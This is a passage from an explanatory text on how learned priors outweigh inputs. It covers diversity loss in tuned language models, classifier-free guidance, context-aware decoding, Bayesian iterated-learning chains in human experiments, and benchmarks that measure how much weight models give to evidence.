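To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models. These results are stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it is this large. They measured probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the probability of the whole answer, so their α cannot be inserted into it directly. Equally correct answers may also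 differ in clarity, in which case raters may have good reasons to prefer the more predictable one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range.

Even if the theory is right, it explains only some overrides. The exponent γ applies to all of p_base(x|c), so it sharpens the evidence along with the prior. In the earlier example, the prior odds against a rare output are 99 to 1. If the input favours that output 20 to 1, a γ of 2 lowers its probability from 17% to 4%, but if the input favours it 10,000 to 1, the same γ raises its probability from 99% to 99.99%. Typicality bias of this form should therefore make answers to open questions more uniform without weakening the effect of clear instructions. Preference tuning would weaken that effect only if raters favoured text that is common in general, whatever the prompt.

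GPT-4o shows the same pattern. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 trials. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. The instruction affected which answer the model gave, but the model gave the more probable answer every time instead of mixing the two as asked.

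Other results from Jang and colleagues suggest that preference data is not the only cause. They measured how far models' answers differed from requested distributions, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Mistral-7B's distance rose from 0.20 before instruction tuning to 0.45 after it, although its developers describe tuning only on example answers, without human preference ratings. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after tuning on example answers, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Preference tuning added more than any other stage, but less than half of the total increase.

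The stage that removes the most variety also depends on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of the open model Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages. The Think version learned from example answers written by two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning at that first stage, then another 4% in preference tuning. The Instruct version, whose examples came from more varied sources, was 38% below the base model after the first stage and lost another 23% in preference tuning. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the Instruct version started from the Think version's weights. A model that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement.

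*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on biased raters. It attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours concentrating on a few outcomes even when others are as good. The penalty for moving away from the base model opposes this pressure but does not remove it. The paper's remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so an answer earns less the more often the model gives it.

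Zhang and colleagues' own remedy requires no training. Instead of one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may be unnecessary. In Jang and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o for a list of examples cut the average distance to the requested distribution from 0.52 to 0.03, and asking for probabilities did equally well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares requests for many answers with and without probabilities, using simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the one with probabilities 87%. The benefit seems to come from requesting several answers at once, because each new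 answer can then depend on the earlier ones.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators have a more direct way to strengthen the input. Classifier-free guidance, the method for which Ho and Salimans trained a network both with and without its input, aims to sample in proportion to

p(x) × p(c|x)^(1+w)

where w is the strength of the guidance, so that the likelihood exponent is 1+w. The difficulty is that the network does not provide p(c|x), the probability of the prompt given the picture. Bayes' rule supplies it indirectly, since p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). Substituting this ratio gives

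p(x|c) × [p(x|c) / p(x)]^w

or, in logarithms and up to a constant,

(1+w) log p(x|c) − w log p(x)

The same network computes both terms, the first with the prompt and the second without it. No separate classifier is necessary, hence the name. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture once with the prompt and once without, then moves past the first prediction in the direction away from the second. Zhou and colleagues' models do the same with the scores for the next image token. In some software, the guidance scale is 1+w, so a scale of 1 means no guidance.

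Guidance has a large effect on rare outputs. The earlier output, with prior odds of 99 to 1 against it and an input that favours it 20 to 1, appears 17% of the time without guidance. With w = 1, the evidence counts twice, so the factor of 20 becomes 20² = 400. The odds are then 400 to 99 in the output's favour, and its share rises to 80%.

In this case, guidance gives the input more weight than Bayes' rule would. Users often prefer that, because someone who mentions a rare thing usually wants to see it. Guidance can also correct a model that gives the input too little weight. If the model's likelihood exponent is 0.5, setting w = 1 doubles the exponent and restores Bayes' rule. An explicit request that produced the rare output half the time would then produce it 99% of the time.

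Diffusion sampling only approximates the formula. A diffusion model works through a series of noisy versions of the picture, and guidance strengthens the evidence separately at each noise level. Strengthening the evidence and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise and then strengthening the evidence, so the guided steps do not sample from p(x) × p(c|x)^(1+w), even if both predictions are perfect. In practice both predictions contain errors, and guidance multiplies the errors in their difference along with the signal.

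The loss of diversity follows from the formula. If two kinds of dog picture are equally common but one fits the prompt "a dog" better by 3 to 2, the less typical kind makes up 40% of the output without guidance. Joo and colleagues generated their pictures at a guidance scale of 7, which raises the evidence to the seventh power. At that scale the odds become about 17 to 1, and the less typical kind falls to 6%. Guidance thus weakens the model's general default but creates a new one for each prompt, the picture that fits the prompt most clearly.

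Strong guidance also makes images less realistic, because it pushes the predictions beyond anything the network learned to produce. Zhou and colleagues generated images from only the difference between the two predictions, which corresponds to unlimited guidance, and the textures became excessively complex. Chen and colleagues warn that the difference can be especially unstable for prompts unlike the training data. Users would often want more guidance for these prompts.

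### Context-aware decoding

Language models face a similar conflict when a user supplies a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Context-aware decoding applies the guidance formula to each token of the answer. Let d be the document, q the question and x_<t the part of the answer already written. The model scores each candidate for the next token x_t as

(1+w) log p(x_t | d, q, x_<t) − w log p(x_t | q, x_<t)

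and converts the scores back into probabilities. The second term is the model's answer from memory, without the document.

Suppose a company has moved, and the document names its new city. With the document, the model gives the old city a probability of 60% and the new one 30%. Without the document, it gives them 90% and 1%. The document makes the new city 30 times as probable and the old one less probable, but the old one is still more probable than the new one. With w = 1, the new city scores 0.30 × 0.30/0.01 = 9 and the old one 0.60 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.4. If only these two cities are counted, the new one now has a probability of 96%.

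The method is useful only when the document is more reliable than the model's memory, because it amplifies an outdated or mistaken document just as strongly as an accurate one. It can also promote odd tokens. If the document raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the ratio of 100 is larger than the new city's ratio of 30, and at high values of w the ratio outweighs the probability. As in image generation, the result is an approximation, because correcting one token at a time does not give the same distribution as applying the formula to whole answers.

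### Repairs in training and repairs at sampling

More complete captions, more varied tuning examples, and rewards that do not favour the most common answer all change what a network learns. Farid and colleagues improved MaskGIT by adding a second training task, in which the network had to predict its own internal representation of hidden parts of the picture. It then drew more of the new combinations correctly. *Sample What You Say* (2026) proposes training language models to sample from the distributions they can describe.

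Context-aware decoding, changes to attention and requests for several answers all leave the weights unchanged. Guidance also leaves them unchanged during generation, although image models usually need some training without captions before they can use it. These methods can only use distinctions that the network already makes. If an image generator responds to "hevonen", the Finnish word for "horse", exactly as it responds to an empty prompt, the difference between its two predictions is zero, and stronger guidance will not steer the image toward a horse.

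Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' lost variety can be restored at sampling. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at sampling cannot solve the problem alone, mainly because switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore variety. However, they did not test asking for several answers in one response. GPT-4o's accurate lists suggest that a tuned model can retain information about a distribution that its single answers no longer reflect. Such lists do not help when an application needs one independent answer per call, as simulated surveys do. Jang and colleagues varied the question wording and option order in such surveys, but this reduced the error by only 21%.

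Fixes applied during sampling also add computation every time the model runs. Guidance roughly doubles the computation because the network must make every prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Zhou and colleagues saved about a quarter of the attention computation, with little loss of quality, by reusing intermediate results from the prediction with the prompt.

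## Why chains of people and Bayesian learners drift to their priors

When one person's output becomes the next person's input, even a slight pull toward the prior can add up, because it acts again at every step. Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, showed this in his 1932 book *Remembering*, which describes serial reproduction experiments with stories and pictures. Xu and Griffiths describe two of his best-known chains. In one, an Egyptian hieroglyph that resembled an owl turned into a cat over a series of redrawings. In the other, English speakers passed on "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and many of its supernatural details disappeared or were replaced by things familiar in English culture. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct memories partly from what their culture leads them to expect, and that a chain exaggerates the effect.

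These chains illustrate the idea better than they test it. Wagoner, in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, says later psychologists often criticised them as loosely controlled, but defends Bartlett's close observation of individuals as a different kind of experiment. At least one famous series has also failed to replicate. In it, an ambiguous drawing captioned "portrait d'homme" ("portrait of a man") gradually turned into an obvious face. Carbon and Albrecht, in *Bartlett's schema theory*, had students rate the first six of Bartlett's reproductions for resemblance to a face, and the average score rose from 3.0 to 6.6 out of 7. When they ran new chains with 177 students, the score fell from 4.0 to 3.3 over six rounds. It also fell when they explicitly told another group to draw "the face" they had seen.

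It is hard to say whether this failure counts against Bartlett's idea, because nobody measured what the students expected such drawings to look like. If they expected abstract doodles, the chains drifted toward their expectations, as Bartlett proposed. Testing the idea requires a task where the researchers know the prior before the chain starts.

### Rising lines

One experiment that Xu and Griffiths cite in support of the theory meets this condition. Each of 288 students learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. In each of 50 practice trials, the student saw a horizontal bar, set the height of a vertical one and then saw the correct height. The student then completed 50 more trials without correction, and these answers became the practice material for the next student. Earlier research had shown that people find it easiest to learn a rising straight line, where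 a wider bar always means a taller one.

The researchers started chains from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs of widths and heights, running eight chains of nine students for each. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line, usually within a few students. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the end. The falling lines are consistent with the theory, since people may well have a prior that gives most of its weight to rising lines and a little to falling ones. But with only 32 short chains, we can't tell whether the final proportions match such a prior, or whether the three falling chains would also have switched to rising lines if they had been longer.

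Chains can also reproduce patterns found outside the laboratory. In languages with only three colour terms, one term usually covers light colours, another dark colours and the third reddish ones. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that when people learned artificial colour vocabularies from one another, the vocabularies moved toward such patterns.

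### The convergence theorem

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that, under certain conditions, a chain of Bayesian learners converges exactly to the prior.

Suppose people pass along descriptions of a picture that shows either a common motif or a rare one. Each reader decides which motif the description refers to, then writes a new description for the next reader. Before reading, everyone gives the common motif a probability of 80% and the rare one 20%. Writers name the motif they have in mind 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader should give the rare motif a probability of 1/13 (about 8%) after reading "common" and 3/7 (about 43%) after reading "rare". Assume that readers sample, meaning they pick each motif with exactly these probabilities.

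Suppose 800 of 1,000 readers have picked the common motif and 200 the rare one. The 800 write "common" 600 times and "rare" 200 times, while the other 200 write "common" 50 times and "rare" 150 times. The next 1,000 readers therefore receive 650 "common" descriptions and 350 "rare" ones. One in thirteen of the 650 readers picks the rare motif, as do three in seven of the 350, which adds 50 readers to 150. The total is 200 again, so the split stays at 80 to 20.

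Any other split moves toward this one. If all 1,000 chains start from the rare motif, 341 readers pick it in the next round, then 225, then 204. The starting picture soon makes almost no difference, because only the first reader in each chain sees it, while the prior influences every reader's choice.

The general proof follows the same route. Let h be a learner's hypothesis, such as a motif or a language, and let d be the data that one learner produces for the next. Suppose that the hypotheses at some step already follow the prior P(h). The data then follow the distribution P(d), which is the sum of P(d|h)P(h) over all hypotheses. The probability that the next learner picks a particular hypothesis h′ is

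Σ_d P(h′|d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h′) P(h′) = P(h′)

where Σ_d means a sum over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to 1. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain. The rest comes from the theory of Markov chains, which are sequences where each state depends only on the one before it. If such a chain has finitely many states, can get from each of them to every other and does not cycle through them at fixed intervals, it has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any start.

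The second half of the theorem is that the data converge to P(d), which can look quite different from the prior over hypotheses. This matters to anyone who sees only the outputs. In the example, 20% of readers end up believing in the rare motif, but 35% of the descriptions name it.

Statisticians use the same kind of chain in Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing from a joint distribution of several variables when drawing from it directly is too difficult. The method draws each variable in turn, given the current values of the others. Learners who alternate between drawing h from P(h|d) and drawing d from P(d|h) are carrying out Gibbs sampling for the joint distribution P(d|h)P(h). Griffiths and Kalish could therefore use existing results about the method, including that the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

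The theorem also implies that a chain will converge to the prior regardless of how much data each learner gets. To check this, Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners choosing among 260 tiny artificial languages and varied the number of examples per learner from one to ten. With more examples, the chains kept each language for longer, but over thousands of steps every language still appeared about as often as its prior probability predicted.

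### Fish widths

For a single quantity, such as the width of a fish, theory also predicts the path. As explained earlier, the best estimate gives a share λ of the weight to the impression and 1−λ to the prior mean μ0. When each estimate becomes the next person's stimulus, the expected distance from μ0 therefore shrinks by the factor λ at every step:

expected value of x_n − μ0 = λⁿ × (x_0 − μ0)

With λ = 0.8, the distance halves in about three steps, since 0.8³ is about 0.51, and about a tenth remains after ten. A fish that starts 20 mm wider than average is expected to be about 10 mm wider than average after three people and 2 mm wider after ten. Each person preserves four fifths of the fish's difference from the average, so a one-step test would suggest fairly good memory.

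The widths in each chain keep varying because noise enters at each step. If people sample their estimates and reproduce them imprecisely, the widths end up spread around μ0 with variance σ0² + σx², the variance of the prior plus that of the perceptual noise. If they always stored the best estimate and reproduced it perfectly, every chain would converge to exactly μ0 and stay there.

Xu and Griffiths tested these predictions by giving students a prior. Two groups learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. The students then saw a farmed fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it. Each student's 120 reconstructions became the next student's stimuli, and each group's chains ran through 18 students. The first student's reconstructions averaged 4.2 cm in both groups. By the last student, the averages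 were 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm.

The groups separated in the predicted direction, but both ended well below the widths they had been trained on. Slow convergence does not explain the gap, because the reconstructions moved about a third of the way toward the centre at each step (λ ≈ 0.66). At that rate, 18 steps should have been plenty.

Xu and Griffiths suggest that the students already expected fish to be narrower and combined this expectation with their training. In a version without training, the chains settled at 3.54 cm, lower than they had started. Combining the two can explain the result for the group trained on wide fish, because 3.68 lies between 3.54 and 4.72, but not the other group's result of 3.20, which is below both 3.54 and 3.66.

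A small error in reproduction might explain the gap in the group trained on narrow fish. If people draw every fish too narrow by an amount b, the chain settles b/(1−λ) below the prior mean. With λ at 0.66, an error of 1.5 mm per step would lower the end point by about 4.4 mm, which is roughly the size of that gap. Xu and Griffiths reject a simple downward drift because nearly all the chains that began with very narrow fish moved up, but a small constant error combined with a pull toward the prior mean would also produce that pattern. The end point of a chain can therefore reflect both the prior and a magnified reproduction error.

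A chain does not need several people. In a further experiment, each student unknowingly received their own earlier reconstructions, and the chains settled after about 20 steps, averaging 3.32 cm and 4.01 cm in the two groups. Xu and Griffiths also trained students on two species of fish, one narrow and one wide, distinguished by colour. Two separate peaks fitted the final widths better than one for 18 of 34 students when the fish appeared in grey, and for 34 of 35 when the colour was visible. At least for some people, a chain can thus recover the shape of a prior as well as its average, and an informative cue such as colour can determine which part of the prior applies.

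### Expectation or precision

Chains can also reveal priors that no experimenter has taught. *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* (Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, 2021) reports 85 online experiments with 9,202 participants. Each participant saw a dot on a picture and later placed it from memory, and the next participant saw the dot in its new position. About 500 chains per picture started from random positions and ran for 20 steps. The dots gathered near edges and corners on simple shapes and formed more complicated patterns on photographs. When half of a face faded into the background, the dots still gathered where the missing eye would have been.

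Langlois and colleagues tested how well other participants noticed small shifts in a dot's position. People noticed them best in the places where the dots had gathered, with an average correlation of 0.82 after correction for measurement noise. This contradicts the traditional explanation, which is that people remember every position equally well but expect dots to be near landmarks. In that case, small shifts near a landmark should be hard to notice, because memory would pull both positions toward the same place. Langlois and colleagues conclude that people encode positions near landmarks more precisely, and in their model the prior revealed by the chain is proportional to this precision.

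A chain's responses can gather in one place even if nobody expects the dot to be there, because people are more precise about some places than others. Suppose a dot can be in one of two places, and people misplace it 5% of the time when they see it in the first and 20% of the time when they see it in the second. Over a long chain, the dot spends 80% of its time in the first place because it leaves less often. Langlois and colleagues found evidence against this simple version for their pictures, because neighbouring dots tended to shift in similar directions, which random errors would not cause.

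*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* draws a related distinction between what is easy to encode and what people guess when they remember nothing. The rising lines could be an example of either. Griffiths and Kalish's use of "prior" covers both, because they mean everything that affects how easily a learner comes to adopt a hypothesis. This broad meaning is enough to predict where a chain will go, but not to explain why. Someone who wants to change the outcome would need to know whether to work on people's expectations or on their accuracy.

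### Sampling and maximising

Besides Bayes' rule, the proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, that each samples a hypothesis from its posterior, and that they judge correctly how the data they receive were produced. Each learner must also use only the previous learner's output, and the chain must be able to reach every hypothesis.

Sampling is the most disputed of these premises. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should always pick the more probable motif. A chain of such readers, called maximisers, can end somewhere other than the prior.

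When descriptions are right 75% of the time, a reader who sees "rare" still gives the common motif a probability of 57%. A maximiser therefore picks the common motif whatever the description says, and the rare one disappears at the first step. When descriptions are right 90% of the time, a reader who sees "rare" gives the rare motif a probability of 69%, so a maximiser believes every description and the prior no longer affects its decisions. At each step, errors turn a tenth of the rare motifs into common ones and a tenth of the common ones into rare ones, so the chain eventually has equal shares of both.

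Share of readers who pick the rare motif when the chain starts from it:

| Readers | Accuracy of descriptions | After 1 step | After 3 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samplers | 75% | 34% | 20% | 20% |
| Samplers | 90% | 63% | 32% | 20% |
| Maximisers | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximisers | 90% | 90% | 76% | 50% |

The change happens at 80% accuracy, where one description exactly balances the prior odds of 4 to 1. Raising accuracy from 79% to 81% would move the maximisers' end point from 0% rare motifs to 50%, while the samplers' would stay at 20%.

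The even split depends on every description naming a motif. If half of them name neither, maximisers pick the common motif in all those cases. With 90% accuracy on the remaining descriptions, the rare motif ends at about 8%. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give the same figure for any prior that assigns the common motif a probability between 50% and 90%. Within this range, the prior affects only which motif maximisers pick when the description names neither, and its strength has no effect.

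A weak preference can therefore have large consequences. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, simulated maximisers who learned artificial languages with four meanings. Each meaning belonged to one of four classes, similar to types of word ending, and a fully regular language used the same class for all four meanings. The prior made any one fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as a fully irregular one. Only four of the 256 possible languages were fully regular, so their combined prior probability was about 2%. In the long run, they made up 58% of the languages in chains where each learner heard ten examples, and 84% where each heard three. With three examples, at least one meaning is always missing, and a maximiser fills the gap with whatever the prior favours, however slightly.

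Dowman and colleagues argue that strong regularities in human languages therefore need not reflect strong innate biases. This conclusion does not hold if learners sample, because the distribution of final languages then matches the prior exactly. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in many experiments choose options roughly in proportion to their probability, which favours sampling. But maximising gives a learner the best chance of acquiring the teacher's language. Neither argument settles what people do when they learn a language.

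### Slow chains and stuck chains

A chain that has not reached its prior may need more steps. If the descriptions in the two-motif example were right 99.9% of the time, samplers would still end at 20% rare motifs, but halving the distance to that end point would take about 110 steps. At 90% accuracy, it would take just over one step. Researchers using nine or even 20 people per chain could easily mistake the slow chain for one that preserves its input.

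If the descriptions were never wrong, the chain would never move. Each motif would be what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that a chain enters but never leaves. The premise that every hypothesis is reachable would fail, and the end point would depend entirely on the start. The theorem applies again if an error is possible in each direction, however rare, although convergence may take too long to matter in practice.

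The human experiments provide little evidence about how often chains get stuck. In the version where students received their own reconstructions, each student produced three chains, which started with a narrow, a medium and a wide fish. Xu and Griffiths excluded students whose chains from the narrow and wide fish did not cross the chain from the medium fish. The results are therefore informative about where chains settle when they do, but the exclusion removed the cases in which chains stayed dependent on their starting width.

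The choice of teachers can also affect speed. *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality in human language* describes simulations of how languages come to build words from reusable parts. When agents learned from other learners, such languages became dominant in most runs after four generations, more than ten times faster than with the other choice of teachers. They eventually became dominant in both cases.

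### Misjudged evidence and several teachers

If learners misjudge the data, the chain no longer settles at their prior. Suppose descriptions are 90% accurate, so each one favors the motif it names by 9 to 1. Readers with a likelihood exponent β (introduced earlier) of 0.5 treat those odds as 3 to 1, as if descriptions were right only 75% of the time. If they otherwise sample correctly, the rare motif ends at 16% instead of its prior of 20%. A chain of learners who underuse their input therefore goes past the prior and makes common things more common than any learner expects. With a β of 2, which exaggerates the evidence, the rare motif ends at 41%.

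A more natural misjudgment arises when people have several teachers. Griffiths and Kalish show that large populations also converge to the prior if each learner has one randomly chosen teacher. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) had learners hear each sentence from a different member of the previous generation. The learners still had to choose a single grammar, and they assumed that one speaker had produced all their sentences. They chose by sampling from their posterior, and their prior gave one of the two grammars a probability of 60%.

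With one sentence per learner, that grammar settled at 60% of the population, as the theorem predicts. When both grammars were equally common at the start, it reached 82% with two sentences and 98% with three. If fewer than about 45% of the population used the favoured grammar at the start, the other grammar took over instead, although under the theorem the starting point should not affect the outcome.

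This happens because the learners assume that all their sentences come from one speaker, which makes them overrate majorities. Smith assumed that speakers make an error 5% of the time. If three sentences do come from one speaker and two of them fit the first grammar, the evidence favors that grammar by 19 to 1. If they come from three different speakers, the same majority is much weaker evidence of which grammar is more common. Each generation therefore exaggerates the lead that the more common grammar had in the previous generation. Smith notes that learners who took the variety of speakers into account might restore the original result, so the cause of the failure may be the mistaken assumption rather than the number of teachers.

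### Learners who differ or remember

The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior, but learners in real populations have different priors. *When extremists win* finds that a chain of such learners often does not end at the average of their priors, because those with the most extreme biases distort the outcome.

In the two-motif example, half the readers might consider the motifs equally likely while the other half give the rare one only a 1% chance, with the two kinds of reader mixed at random along the chain. If all of them sample from their posteriors and the descriptions are right 90% of the time, the rare motif ends up at about 15%, which is below the average prior of 25.5% and matches neither group's prior. Readers with the extreme prior mostly disregard what they receive, while the others pass on much of what the extreme readers wrote.

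Langlois and colleagues checked for such differences by running chains within single participants for one shape and one photograph. The patterns resembled those from chains of different people but were noisier. They add that people may still differ in how strongly particular landmarks attract them, a difference their main experiments could not detect.

Letting readers see earlier descriptions causes another problem. If they see the last five and treat them as independent reports of the same motif, they make much the same mistake as Smith's learners, and an early run of one motif can reinforce itself. If they can see the entire chain, the first few descriptions may influence every later one.

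The experiments with people show little sign that they rely on steps before the current one. When students worked on their own reconstructions, Xu and Griffiths found that the previous fish in a chain predicted almost nothing about the next reconstruction after accounting for the current fish. Langlois and colleagues inserted trials with randomly placed dots between the real ones, which should have disrupted any reliance on earlier trials, but the results did not change significantly. Both experiments were designed to keep people from using earlier steps, however, so they are weak evidence about chains where those steps are visible.

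### Evidence from outside the chain

The theorem also leaves out new information about the world, although people normally talk about things they can see. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, a language specifies which words go with which events but implies nothing about which events are likely, so seeing the events alone cannot favour one language over another. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) drops this assumption. If people think words tend to match the natural groups of things around them, the things themselves are evidence about the language.

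Under this assumption, Perfors and Navarro show that the chain ends approximately at what learners would believe, on average, after seeing a typical sample of events but before hearing any words, so the result depends on both the prior and the world. It is approximate because the derivation treats each learner's sample as representative of all events. When learners see no events, the chain again ends at the prior.

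They tested the idea by having people learn invented words for 36 squares that varied in size and brightness. One condition had a gap between the small and large sizes, another had a gap between the dark and light shades, and a third had no gap. Each condition had two chains of 20 people, and every chain started from 36 random words. By the end, the words mostly separated small squares from large ones where the gap was in size, and dark squares from light ones where it was in brightness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the final vocabularies matched the expected division at about 0.7 in both of these conditions. Without a gap, they matched neither division better than chance. Two chains per condition is a small sample, but all four chains with a gap moved toward the predicted division.

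The same principle applies whenever every learner receives the same evidence from outside the chain. Suppose each reader of the descriptions also sees a blurred copy of the original picture that fits the rare motif four times as well as the common one. The copy cancels the prior odds of 4 to 1 for the common motif, so readers who combine it correctly with the description behave as if they had no preference. Samplers then end at 50% rare motifs instead of 20%. The original picture keeps its influence however long the chain runs, because every reader sees a blurred copy of it.

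## Measuring how far the prior outweighs the input

To distinguish a strong prior from a neglected input, a researcher has to change the input by known amounts and measure how much the answers change in response. The measures below do this in different ways and can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Slopes on known inputs

For numerical estimates, the simplest measure is the slope of a line fitted to the model's estimates plotted against the true values. If a model estimates the positions of many markers, the slope is 1 when it reads every position correctly and 0 when it gives the same answer every time. In the formula for the fish's width, the slope is λ, so the prior weight is 1 minus the slope.

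Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, built a benchmark called BayesBench on this idea. Nine language models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, as a picture or as both. Ma and colleagues fitted each model's answers with

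answer = (1−w) × x + w × μp

where x is the true value, μp the centre of the prior and w the prior weight. This is the fish formula in other symbols.

A high w is not necessarily a fault, because leaning toward the average makes noisy estimates more accurate, so BayesBench scores how w changes. Ma and colleagues altered the tasks in five ways that should each raise w in a Bayesian estimator. Constant blur and gradually increasing blur make the picture less precise. A longer history, of up to 20 earlier trials, strengthens the prior. One extra prompt warns that the data are noisy and asks for Bayesian behaviour, and another gives the range of recent values. A model gains a point each time w rises or stays the same and loses a point each time it falls, so the total over the three tasks with pictures ranges from −15 to 15.

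If an alteration pushes w above 0.9, the model gets no point, even though w has moved in the right direction. At that weight, the true value would have to change by ten units to change the answer by one, so the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The altered inputs still contained useful information, which a Bayesian estimator would have kept using. Without the cutoff, a model could earn points by ignoring every blurred picture.

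GPT-5 Mini had the highest total score across the three tasks, 11.9, followed by Llama 4 Maverick with 10.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, 0.7. Yet GPT-5 Mini was poor at combining text with pictures. On the path task, compared with the error from always guessing the middle of the range, its typical error was about 1% as large when given a text description and about 20% as large when given a picture. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its squared error, so the text should have counted about 400 times as much as the picture. But when GPT-5 Mini was given both, the picture still noticeably affected its answers.

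Such a model can remain very accurate. Its error would be 1% if it ignored the picture and about 2.2% if it gave the picture a weight of 10%. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy came from having one nearly perfect source, probably with help from step-by-step reasoning, which Ma and colleagues could reduce but not switch off. Its high consistency score does not contradict this, because the score counts only the direction of changes in w, not their size.

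The scoring has other weaknesses. A model whose w never changed would get the full 15 points, provided that w was not above 0.9. The prompt that asks for Bayesian behaviour partly tests whether the model follows instructions. Each prompt also included earlier trials with the model's own answers, so μp mostly reflects the recent session rather than what the model learned in training. A model that reads the input perfectly but avoids extreme numbers would also produce a flat slope, even without relying on a prior.

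Measuring two slopes and dividing one by the other removes this last problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave language models a record of coin tosses, followed by m new tosses, and asked for an estimate. Let a be the slope of the estimate on the share of heads in the old record, and S its slope on the share of heads in the new tosses. The weight of the old record, measured in new tosses, is

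weight = m × a/S

An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen n old tosses has a = n/(n+m+2) and S = m/(n+m+2), so the weight is exactly n. If a model squeezes all its answers toward the middle, both slopes shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Across nine open models, 64 old tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed every toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. The weight the largest model gave a summary of 64 tosses also varied with the question. It was 9 when Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts, and the weight was between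 58 and 67 in either format. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

The weight a model gives its prior estimate depends on the prompt format and the question, so a reported weight applies only to the format and question tested. A different prompt could change it severalfold.

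Some answers are separate options and not points on a scale. For these, researchers can fit a slope to log-odds, as Kawada and Kellis (2026) did in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They first measured how probable each answer was when a model worked alone, then showed it an answer proposed by a user or a software tool. A calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, for example, when the correct answer is 127. Their equation for the odds between the proposed answer and another one is

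log-odds after = k × log-odds before + push from the proposal

Bayes' rule requires k = 1. For the nine models in their main arithmetic test, k lay between 0.20 and 0.65.

These models gave their own prior too little weight, which is the opposite of override. The exponent k applies to the prior, while β applies to the evidence, so a model could in principle have low values of both. Models were still easier to persuade of answers they already considered likely, but the effect was weaker than under Bayes' rule. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly judged invalid when asked separately. An explicit claim in the prompt evidently influences a model much more than a fifth leg in a picture does. Part of the shortfall in k may be an artefact, however. If the prompt without a proposal measures a model's prior imperfectly, random errors in the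 starting odds flatten the fitted slope.

### Changes in the answer distribution

A slope needs a scale of true values or a list of competing answers with measurable odds. A more general approach compares the whole distribution of answers with and without some added text. For a context c and a question q, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score as

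ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a|c, q) × log [p(a|c, q) / p(a|q)]

where the sum runs over all answers a. This is the KL measure from variational autoencoders, applied here to answers. A score of 0 means that the context changed nothing. If a context raises one of two answers from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.37. If it raises an answer from 1% to 90%, the score is 3.8.

The susceptibility score of a question is its average persuasion score over many contexts:

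χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q)

The average score equals the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A low score means that contexts hardly affect the answer, as expected when the model has a strong prior about the question. The equality holds only if the baseline, p(a|q), is the model's answer distribution averaged over all the contexts. Using the model's answers to the question without any context as the baseline usually gives a higher average score.

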